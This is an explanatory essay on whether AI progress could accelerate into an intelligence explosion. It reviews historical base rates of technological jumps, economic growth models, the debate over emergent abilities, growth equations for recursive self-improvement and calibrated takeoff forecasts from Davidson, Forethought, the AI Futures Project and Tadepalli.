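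The study included only two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, which was based on just two years of earlier contest results. But a ten-year jump is very large in a fast-moving field. If a capability doubles every year, it would have to rise to about 1,000 times its trend to be ten years early, and a hundredfold jump would count as less than seven years. The study therefore gives little evidence against jumps that would be alarming in AI.

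### Three readings of economic history

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts applied Christiano's doubling test to the history of world output, checking whether output had ever doubled in *n* years without first doubling in 4*n* years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. By this test, even the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff, and a fast takeoff would be the first in 5,000 years.

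In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divides this history into periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. The table shows his preferred version. The first speed-up is relative to the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
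|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another mode follows with a speed-up in the same range, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. (The 6.3 years is the pace at which Hanson's model eventually settles. Output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote.)

In Hanson's version, new growth modes can arrive suddenly or gradually. Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so that transition was smoother. But even a smooth transition might give little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the first noticeable sign is a year when the growth rate is 6% higher than usual, for instance 4.24% instead of 4%. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

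This forecast extrapolates from only three speed-ups, one of them in animal brains, and depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson's simpler model adds four exponentials and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Its estimates of the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

David Roodman's model, which he described for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, has no separate modes. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy can invest more in new ideas. In one of his examples, an economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next round of investment is four times as large and raises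 each input from 2 to 6. Output then grows ninefold, to 36, after growing fourfold in the first round.

Roodman fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Starting from 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't take this literally, since innovations need time to spread and resources can run out. When he added natural resources to a related model, the explosion used them up and output collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that growth is unstable and might lead to a boom or a crash. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues jokingly forecast an infinite human population for Friday 13 November 2026, an earlier warning against literal readings. That day has passed, and population growth peaked in 1968.

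Roodman also tested his model by comparing its predictions with data it had not been fitted to. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data up to 1700. Output was again unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicted. These errors suggest that the industrial revolution was more of a break than a smoothly accelerating curve allows, which favours Hanson's picture over Roodman's.

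The ancient data are too poor to settle the matter. Hanson and AI Impacts both relied largely on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, who based his figures for early output mainly on guesses about population. Roodman quotes the compilers of a widely used set of population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces another well-known series, for 10,000 to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concludes that the evidence fits a one-off change around the industrial revolution at least as well as a long acceleration.

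Christiano replied in the comments that poor data weaken both accounts. If the population estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of two, it provides almost no evidence about whether growth sped up afterwards. He still prefers continuous acceleration, because three separate exponentials need more adjustable parameters and fit poorly after 1500, when the data are better. He also suggested how steady growth could look like a break. If an automated tenth of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds at least five percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten. The Atlantic crossing was similar, in that a fast-growing newcomer was too small or too limited to affect the total until it suddenly dominated. Both of AI Impacts' exceptions fall in the period with the worst data, so they are weak precedents for a fast takeoff.

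### The dispute over emergent abilities

Machine learning researchers have their own debate about jumps. In June 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ..." (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). As models grew, their scores on some tasks stayed at the level of random guessing and then rose quickly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. It also reports that Ganguli and colleagues (2022) worried that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

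In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. An exact-match test gives no credit for a nearly right answer. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, such scores can jump while the probability the model gives to each correct piece of text rises smoothly.

For example, suppose a task has 50 steps, any wrong step ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*<sup>50</sup>.

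| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 steps right | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% takes the model from almost always failing the whole task to usually completing it. The last column changes less abruptly than the middle one, but it still grows tenfold because the error rate has fallen tenfold. Real systems can do better than this formula predicts if they notice and correct their mistakes.

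If Schaeffer is right, better measurements could reveal some abilities while they are still developing. The effects can still be sudden, because people who need all 50 steps have little use for a system that completes them 8% of the time. We also can't tell from a smooth curve what will happen when it reaches a given height, as *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* points out on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. So Yudkowsky could still be right that small technical differences can have large effects, even if every emergent ability turns out to have a smooth underlying measure.

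Researchers still disagree. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that scoring largely explains the apparent suddenness. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation, that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt and that extra training helps them follow instructions. But *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes within small models. The study of multi-hop reasoning found results consistent with such transitions but tested too narrow a range of models to confirm them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists under different scoring, prompts and subsets of questions, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

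Even a real transition may be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports advance forecasts for individual training runs, but says it has not shown that such forecasts work for the most advanced systems. Induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, have a known precursor. Researchers know of no such precursor for most of the abilities that worry them. A company also usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no comparison runs to show how often an alarm is false.

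### What a base rate can say about AI

Across the 38 trends, the average chance of a large, robust jump in a given year was about 0.1%, but such jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The second figure is a more useful base rate for asking whether AI will pass some particular level, such as human ability at research, in one leap. The yearly rate would mislead if AI went through a century's worth of progress in a few years. The 14% figure is probably too high for an ordinary technology because of how the researchers chose their cases, but it is far from negligible.

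These figures are evidence about whether the first AI able to take over AI research will arrive abruptly. They are much weaker evidence about what happens next, because none of these technologies took over the work of improving itself. Economic growth is a closer parallel, since new ideas made it possible to support more people, who had more ideas. But that feedback loop depended on human minds and took generations, and it might run much faster in software.

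In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts was unconvinced by arguments that AI progress is especially likely to jump. It called the base rate of such jumps across all technologies "extremely low", but that was before the investigation was complete, and Grace later found jumps more common than she had expected. AI Impacts' main objection to an intelligence explosion is that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate the world. It would take the argument more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or if quantitative models of the loop implied very fast growth.

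## What the growth equations say about a sudden rise

AI Impacts wanted to see quantitative models of the self-improvement loop that implied very fast growth. Economists and AI researchers have since built several, and most start from the same equation.

### Three kinds of growth

Let *A* be some measure of how capable or efficient AI is. The equation makes its rate of increase depend on a power of its current level:

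*dA/dt* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>

The constant *k* sets the overall speed of progress, and the growth exponent *p* determines how strongly existing progress speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *kA*<sup>*p*−1</sup>. As *A* increases, this rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays constant if *p* is 1, and rises if *p* is above 1.

Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*p*</sup> times as long as the one before. In this table, the first doubling always takes a year.

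| Growth exponent *p* | First four doublings, in months | What *A* does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Rises in a straight line |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Rises as the square of time |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Grows exponentially |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Becomes infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Becomes infinite after 24 months |

When *p* is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote at some date, and *A* passes every finite level by then. Mathematicians call this a singularity. It is possible because infinitely many shrinking intervals can add up to a finite time.

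In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec solved the case where *p* is (*n* + 1)/*n* and both *k* and the starting level are 1. The solution, *A* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))<sup>*n*</sup>, becomes infinite at time *n*. With *p* at 1.01, the asymptote is at time 100. At time 1, *A* is 2.73 and an ordinary exponential would be 2.72, so the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart at first. By time 50, *A* is already about 10<sup>30</sup>, and any real process would have run into some limit long before the asymptote.

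Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects *A* to reach infinity. The equation must stop describing reality before the date of its asymptote, though it may first fit well over a large range of capability.

### From Jones's equation to AI research

To apply this to AI, most recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It describes how *L* researchers add to a stock of technology *A*:

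*dA/dt* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *δ* is the researchers' productivity, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, where Jones took *λ* to be at most 1.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily.

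AI could provide that extra effort itself, because better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*, and let *A* be its computational efficiency. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

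*dA/dt* = *δ*(*CA*)<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> = (*δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>)*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

This is the growth equation again, with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. So *p* is above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words when the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. (Published estimates of *r* for AI fall on both sides of 1.)

Suppose *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.6. When *A* doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, while harder problems divide it by 2<sup>0.6</sup>, or 1.52. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15%, and the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

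In this simple version, researchers are the only input to research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. The exponent on the workforce then becomes *λα*, where *α* is the weight of cognitive labour among the inputs to research. If *α* is 0.7 in the example above, *λα* is 0.56. That is less than *β*, so *p* falls to 0.96 and progress slows down. A modest dependence on experiments can therefore prevent acceleration.

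The ratio *r* is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 50% more papers than the last, it takes 75% as long, and growth reaches a vertical asymptote in month 8. If the number of papers triples each time instead, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. The ratio *r* is about 1.7 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

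Ord writes *r* for the exponent *p*, while Forethought writes *r* for the ratio *λ*/*β*. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also uses *r* for the ratio, and links the two quantities with a formula equivalent to *p* = 1 + *β*(*r* − 1). Both quantities have their threshold at 1, so a reader who confuses them will still be right about whether growth accelerates, but may be badly wrong about how fast. If the ratio is 2 and *β* is 0.2, *p* is only 1.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If *p* were 2, each doubling would take half as long as the last.

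### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Economists use a power of *A* largely because it is convenient. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lets the rate of progress be some other function, *f*(*A*). A small gain *dA* then takes time *dA*/*f*(*A*). There is an asymptote if and only if the sum of these times, from the starting level to infinity, is finite.

For powers of *A*, the total is finite whenever *p* is above 1, so all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord's counterexample is

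*dA/dt* = *A* log *A*

The growth rate is now log *A*, which rises with *A*, but too slowly for *A* to become infinite in a finite time. At time *t*, *A* equals *A*<sub>0</sub> raised to the power *e*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *A*<sub>0</sub> is the starting level. Starting from 2, *A* reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 quadrillion at time 4.

Growth might take this form if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, for instance because they learn a little from one another. But a slight change, such as to *A*(log *A*)<sup>2</sup>, brings the asymptote back. Ord says this possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote if feedback were instantaneous.

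### Why the length of each round matters

Each round of feedback takes a certain amount of time, which Ord calls the generation time. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from a loudspeaker to a microphone 30 metres away, so the volume of audio feedback rises in steps too short for people to notice. A round of AI improvement may take months, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next.

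Suppose each round adds *A*<sup>2</sup> to *A*. Starting from 1, the successive levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The corresponding continuous equation, with *p* = 2, would reach infinity in the time the first round takes. Growth in rounds of fixed length is still far faster than exponential, but it can't have an asymptote, because only finitely many rounds can finish by any date and each adds a finite amount.

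An asymptote is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Ord's theorem says that *A* has one if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the rounds' lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so *A* is still finite then. If the gains add up to a finite amount, *A* never passes a fixed limit, even after infinitely many rounds. If the lengths add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and together they take *A* past every finite level.

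If either condition fails, there is no asymptote. Suppose round *n* takes 1/*n* years. The rounds get shorter, but their total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. If round *n* takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years instead, the total time is finite, and there is an asymptote even if each round adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

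These two cases also show that having an asymptote is a poor measure of how dangerous a growth process is. Starting from 1, the process without an asymptote passes a 600-digit number in just over two years, while the process with one reaches only about 70 in its first fifty years and is then still fifty years from its asymptote. How far *A* rises within a few years is what matters to people living through a takeoff, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

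Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to Jones's equation. In their model, an improvement expands the research workforce only after a fixed deployment time. Any such delay removes the asymptote, whatever the value of *r*. In one illustration, with *r* at 1.386, the asymptote comes after about 17 months without a delay. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of *A* instead eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, *A* would go from a thousand to a million in about six months and to a trillion in six more. The proof assumes that all feedback through the workforce is delayed.

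A delay also limits what extra resources can do. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how quickly a small improvement can multiply as it passes through the loop. If the improvement doubles each round and a round takes six months, adding computing power or researchers can't make it double faster than every six months. Faster doubling would require a shorter round or stronger feedback.

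It therefore matters how short the rounds can become. In Ord's examples, redesigning the software around a fixed model takes seconds, developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon unless the slower ones also advance.

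Forethought argues that training runs could keep getting shorter. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a stronger model. Ord expects runs to reach a minimum length eventually. This disagreement matters less for takeoff than for how short runs can eventually get, since cutting a two-month run to two days would speed up progress enormously even if nobody could cut it further.

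*What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a larger gain in one round does not necessarily shorten the next. Doubling times obscure this because they combine the gain per round with the generation time, which is how long each round takes. A one-second loop that doubles *A* has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early model of this kind of explosion. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that the speed of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that people could enlarge this community by buying artificial computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs would halve every two years.

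Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after 4.62 years if annual spending is enough to buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community has. They take 11.11 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years at a hundredth. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community within about 11 years very likely.

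Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years, so computer speed has an asymptote at year 4.

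Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Rise in speed | Date with no minimum | Date with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 4-fold | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 8-fold | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 16-fold | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 32-fold | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 1,024-fold | 34 hours before year 4 | Year 5.25 |
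| 1,048,576-fold | 2 minutes before year 4 | Year 7.75 |

With the minimum, speed rises 32-fold by year 4 and then doubles four times a year, but it never becomes infinite. It still rises 16-fold every year from then on, compared with about 41% a year at the start.

### A steep rise with no starting moment

Solomonoff's example shows that a model can produce a very steep rise with no single moment at which it starts. Every doubling up to year 3.75 follows the same rule as the one before. Someone could define the start as the date when progress passes a chosen growth rate, but a different rate would give a different date. The rule changes only when the three-month minimum stops further acceleration.

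The same is true if AI takes over research gradually. Suppose human and AI researchers are interchangeable, the number of humans is fixed, and AI does a share *s* of the work. A 1% rise in *A* then raises total research labour by *s*%, so the exponent at that point is 1 + *λs* − *β*. The exponent passes 1 when *s* reaches 1/*r*. In the earlier example, with *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.6, this happens when AI does 75% of the work. The growth rate, which had been falling slowly, then starts to rise slowly. Burtsev likewise finds that a system passes smoothly into self-amplifying growth, which may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

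Smooth returns to research are an assumption of these equations, so the equations can't rule out a jump of the kind Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about. If some small technical change suddenly made AI far better at research, *k* or *p* would change abruptly.

An explosion is also hard to predict from early data, because Ord's conditions for one depend on the whole future course of the process. Long stretches of a growth curve can look alike whether or not an asymptote lies ahead. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* grows about 310-fold in the first year and about 81 million-fold by the end of the second, yet never has an asymptote. Ord treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but also wants to know how the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

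Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. Ord's argument makes that very unlikely, but it hardly affects the more common claim that years of progress could fit into months. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he also warns that it could be dangerous without one. If AI made research run ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

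### Efficiency is not intelligence

The derivation from Jones's equation works only if *A* measures efficiency, because it assumes that doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The number of researchers grows, but they don't necessarily get cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example of such a measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure *A* rose 700-fold, although the target ability stayed at the level of a 2019 model.

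Ord sees an efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more. An afterthought in Solomonoff's article suggests another reason the model could be too low. He expected one machine with many times the capacity of a human to achieve far more than the same capacity divided among separate minds, because its parts could share everything they knew. In Jones's equation, that would mean a *λ* above 1.

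It could also overstate the effect on the world. Cheap copies of an AI that lacks some skill will lack it too. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would bring the same success on tasks without such a check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat efficiency and capability as separate quantities. If gains in efficiency add less and less to capability, efficiency can accelerate while capability doesn't. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* gives one possible cause, which is that above human level, AI can no longer learn from better human examples and has to produce better training data itself. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it.

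Rescaling a measure doesn't remove an asymptote if both the original and rescaled versions can rise without limit. If *A* goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite when nothing extraordinary has happened. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability on the tasks in question. AI time horizons behave similarly, so even an infinite time horizon wouldn't show that an AI could learn as efficiently as a person or have original ideas.

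Forethought tries to account for improvements in intelligence by counting a new capability as one doubling of software if it increases AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This puts both kinds of progress on one scale, but someone still has to judge how many ordinary researchers it would take to match a brilliant one.

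## What calibrated models estimate

The growth equations can produce anything from an explosion to a slowdown, depending on the numbers used. Modellers take those numbers from data where they can and guess the rest. Because most of the numbers are uncertain, they give each one a range, draw a value at random from every range, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, helps show which guesses matter most. But if 40% of the runs end in an explosion, the real chance of one is 40% only if the ranges and equations are right.

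### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy is now mainly of historical interest, but later models borrowed much of its structure. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. Astral Codex Ten describes how Davidson estimated the gap between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them. The leading systems of the time had taken about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and an earlier Open Philanthropy report put human-level AI at about 10<sup>35</sup>. AI that could do 20% of jobs had to fall between the two, probably well above 10<sup>24</sup>, since existing systems seemed far from that point. The hundredfold gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed too small to be comparable, while differences in human brain size suggested a gap of less than tenfold. Davidson settled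 on a gap of between ten and a billion times as much effective compute, most likely about 10,000 times.

In the model, AI crosses this gap faster and faster, because impressive systems attract investment and because AI does more of the research. Davidson illustrates the effect on research with a rough calculation. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time AI matches people, diminishing returns might have made a doubling 100 times harder, so the next one takes 4 million researcher-years. But training such an AI requires so much hardware that a tenth of it could then run 100 million copies, and they would get through the work in about two weeks. (Davidson's own figure is about a month.)

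The full model is more conservative, because it accounts for bottlenecks and for researchers duplicating one another's work. It has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. In its median scenario, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years. Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow one to twelve months later. Most changes to the inputs made the process start earlier or later but didn't remove the acceleration. Removing it required more drastic assumptions, such as that extra researchers add almost nothing.

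Some of the inputs are out of date. Davidson expected investment in AI to surge around 2034, and the model originally put human-level AI at about 2040. With newer data, the date moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The three-year figure also depends on capability rising steadily with effective compute, so the model couldn't predict a jump if someone found an approach that worked far better than deep learning, as people at MIRI have long thought possible.

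### Estimating the returns to software research

In later, narrower work at Forethought, Davidson studies whether software progress will keep speeding up without extra hardware once AI does all AI research. The answer depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If both have grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of cumulative research effort.

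*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the data that such estimates use. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every 8.4 months. If research effort doubled every 12 months over the same period, *r* would be 12/8.4, or about 1.4. But nobody has a good measure of research effort. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and using that rate gives an *r* of about 1.2. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would give an *r* of almost 5.

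Published estimates differ by less than this. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision in Forethought's 2025 paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for both vision and language models. The last column of the table shows how long software would take to double ten times, and so improve about a thousandfold, if the first doubling took a month. These times assume that researchers are the only input and never duplicate one another's work.

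| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 months |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 months |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 months |
| Language models (Epoch AI) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 months |

In the chess case each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion, but software still improves a thousandfold in under two years. Over a period this short, the time the first doubling takes can matter more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1. Larger differences in *r* matter a great deal. Ten doublings take two and a half months if *r* is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and about 1,500 years if it is 0.4, the bottom.

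Daniel Eth and Davidson, who made Forethought's original case for a software intelligence explosion in 2025, put *r* between 1 and 4. To estimate how big an explosion might be, Davidson and Houlden combined *r* with further guesses about how much faster research would go as soon as AI took it over and how far software could improve before it reached its limits. They concluded that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten.

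The limits are the least reliable part of this calculation. For its paper, Forethought asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI software might become, then had others review the answers. In the online discussion of the paper, its author agreed that the real uncertainty was far wider than the simulation allowed for. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

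### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model starts earlier, while people still do most of the research, and follows AI through three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The December 2025 version estimates when this will happen by extrapolating the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then adjusts the trend for AI's own contribution to research and for slower future growth in chips and staff.

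One weakness of this method is that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI revenue. The other, the forecasters' favourite, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers' work. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace all the programmers. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. The forecasters were somewhat surprised that all three methods gave similar dates.

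In the second stage, AI develops research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends partly on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automated. It also depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, since a company with unlimited programmers still has limited chips for running experiments.

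The third stage is the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project expects better research taste to drive it, because better coding helps less once experiments are the bottleneck. Researchers with better taste learn more from the same number of experiments, so they could build AI with even better taste. But further improvements also become harder to find. The model compares these two effects using estimates of how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than typical ones do, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

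With the median estimates, ideas run out faster than taste improves. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.79. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the model behind AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff. That earlier model used values of *r* between 1.56 and 2.77. The group became less confident in an explosion mainly because it re-estimated how quickly AI's taste would improve, based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

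The full simulations also include growing supplies of chips, so takeoff can continue even when taste alone wouldn't sustain it. Some runs go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others the acceleration fades, and AI becomes superintelligent only after companies acquire much more computing power. Lifland and colleagues report that since August 2026 the model has also accounted for the time needed to train a new system before its improvements can take effect. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect from Ord's argument about generation times.

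Only some of the model's parameters come from data, and the group describes the others as intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He also thinks how to model takeoff matters more, for now, than the exact value of any parameter. Tadepalli has made the most detailed recent attempt to model takeoff differently.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation adds researchers together in a way that lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The equation implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, a company could always make up for an AI's missing skills by running more copies of it.

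Tadepalli instead treats AI research as a large collection of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, human work becomes the bottleneck. Let *L* be the human research staff, *α* the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* a measure of how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Even with unlimited computing power, total research can't exceed

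*L*(1 − *α*)<sup>−1/(1−*σ*)</sup>

Tadepalli sets *σ* at 0.61. At that value, research can run at most about six times as fast as with people alone if AI can do half the tasks, and at most about 370 times as fast if it can do 90%.

If capability improves but nothing else does, the company runs out of AI workers, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks but can't do more work in total. If they can run only as many AI researchers as the company has human ones, total research can at most double, even if AI can do almost everything.

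Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both returns must be above 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. As natural logarithms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 1.07.

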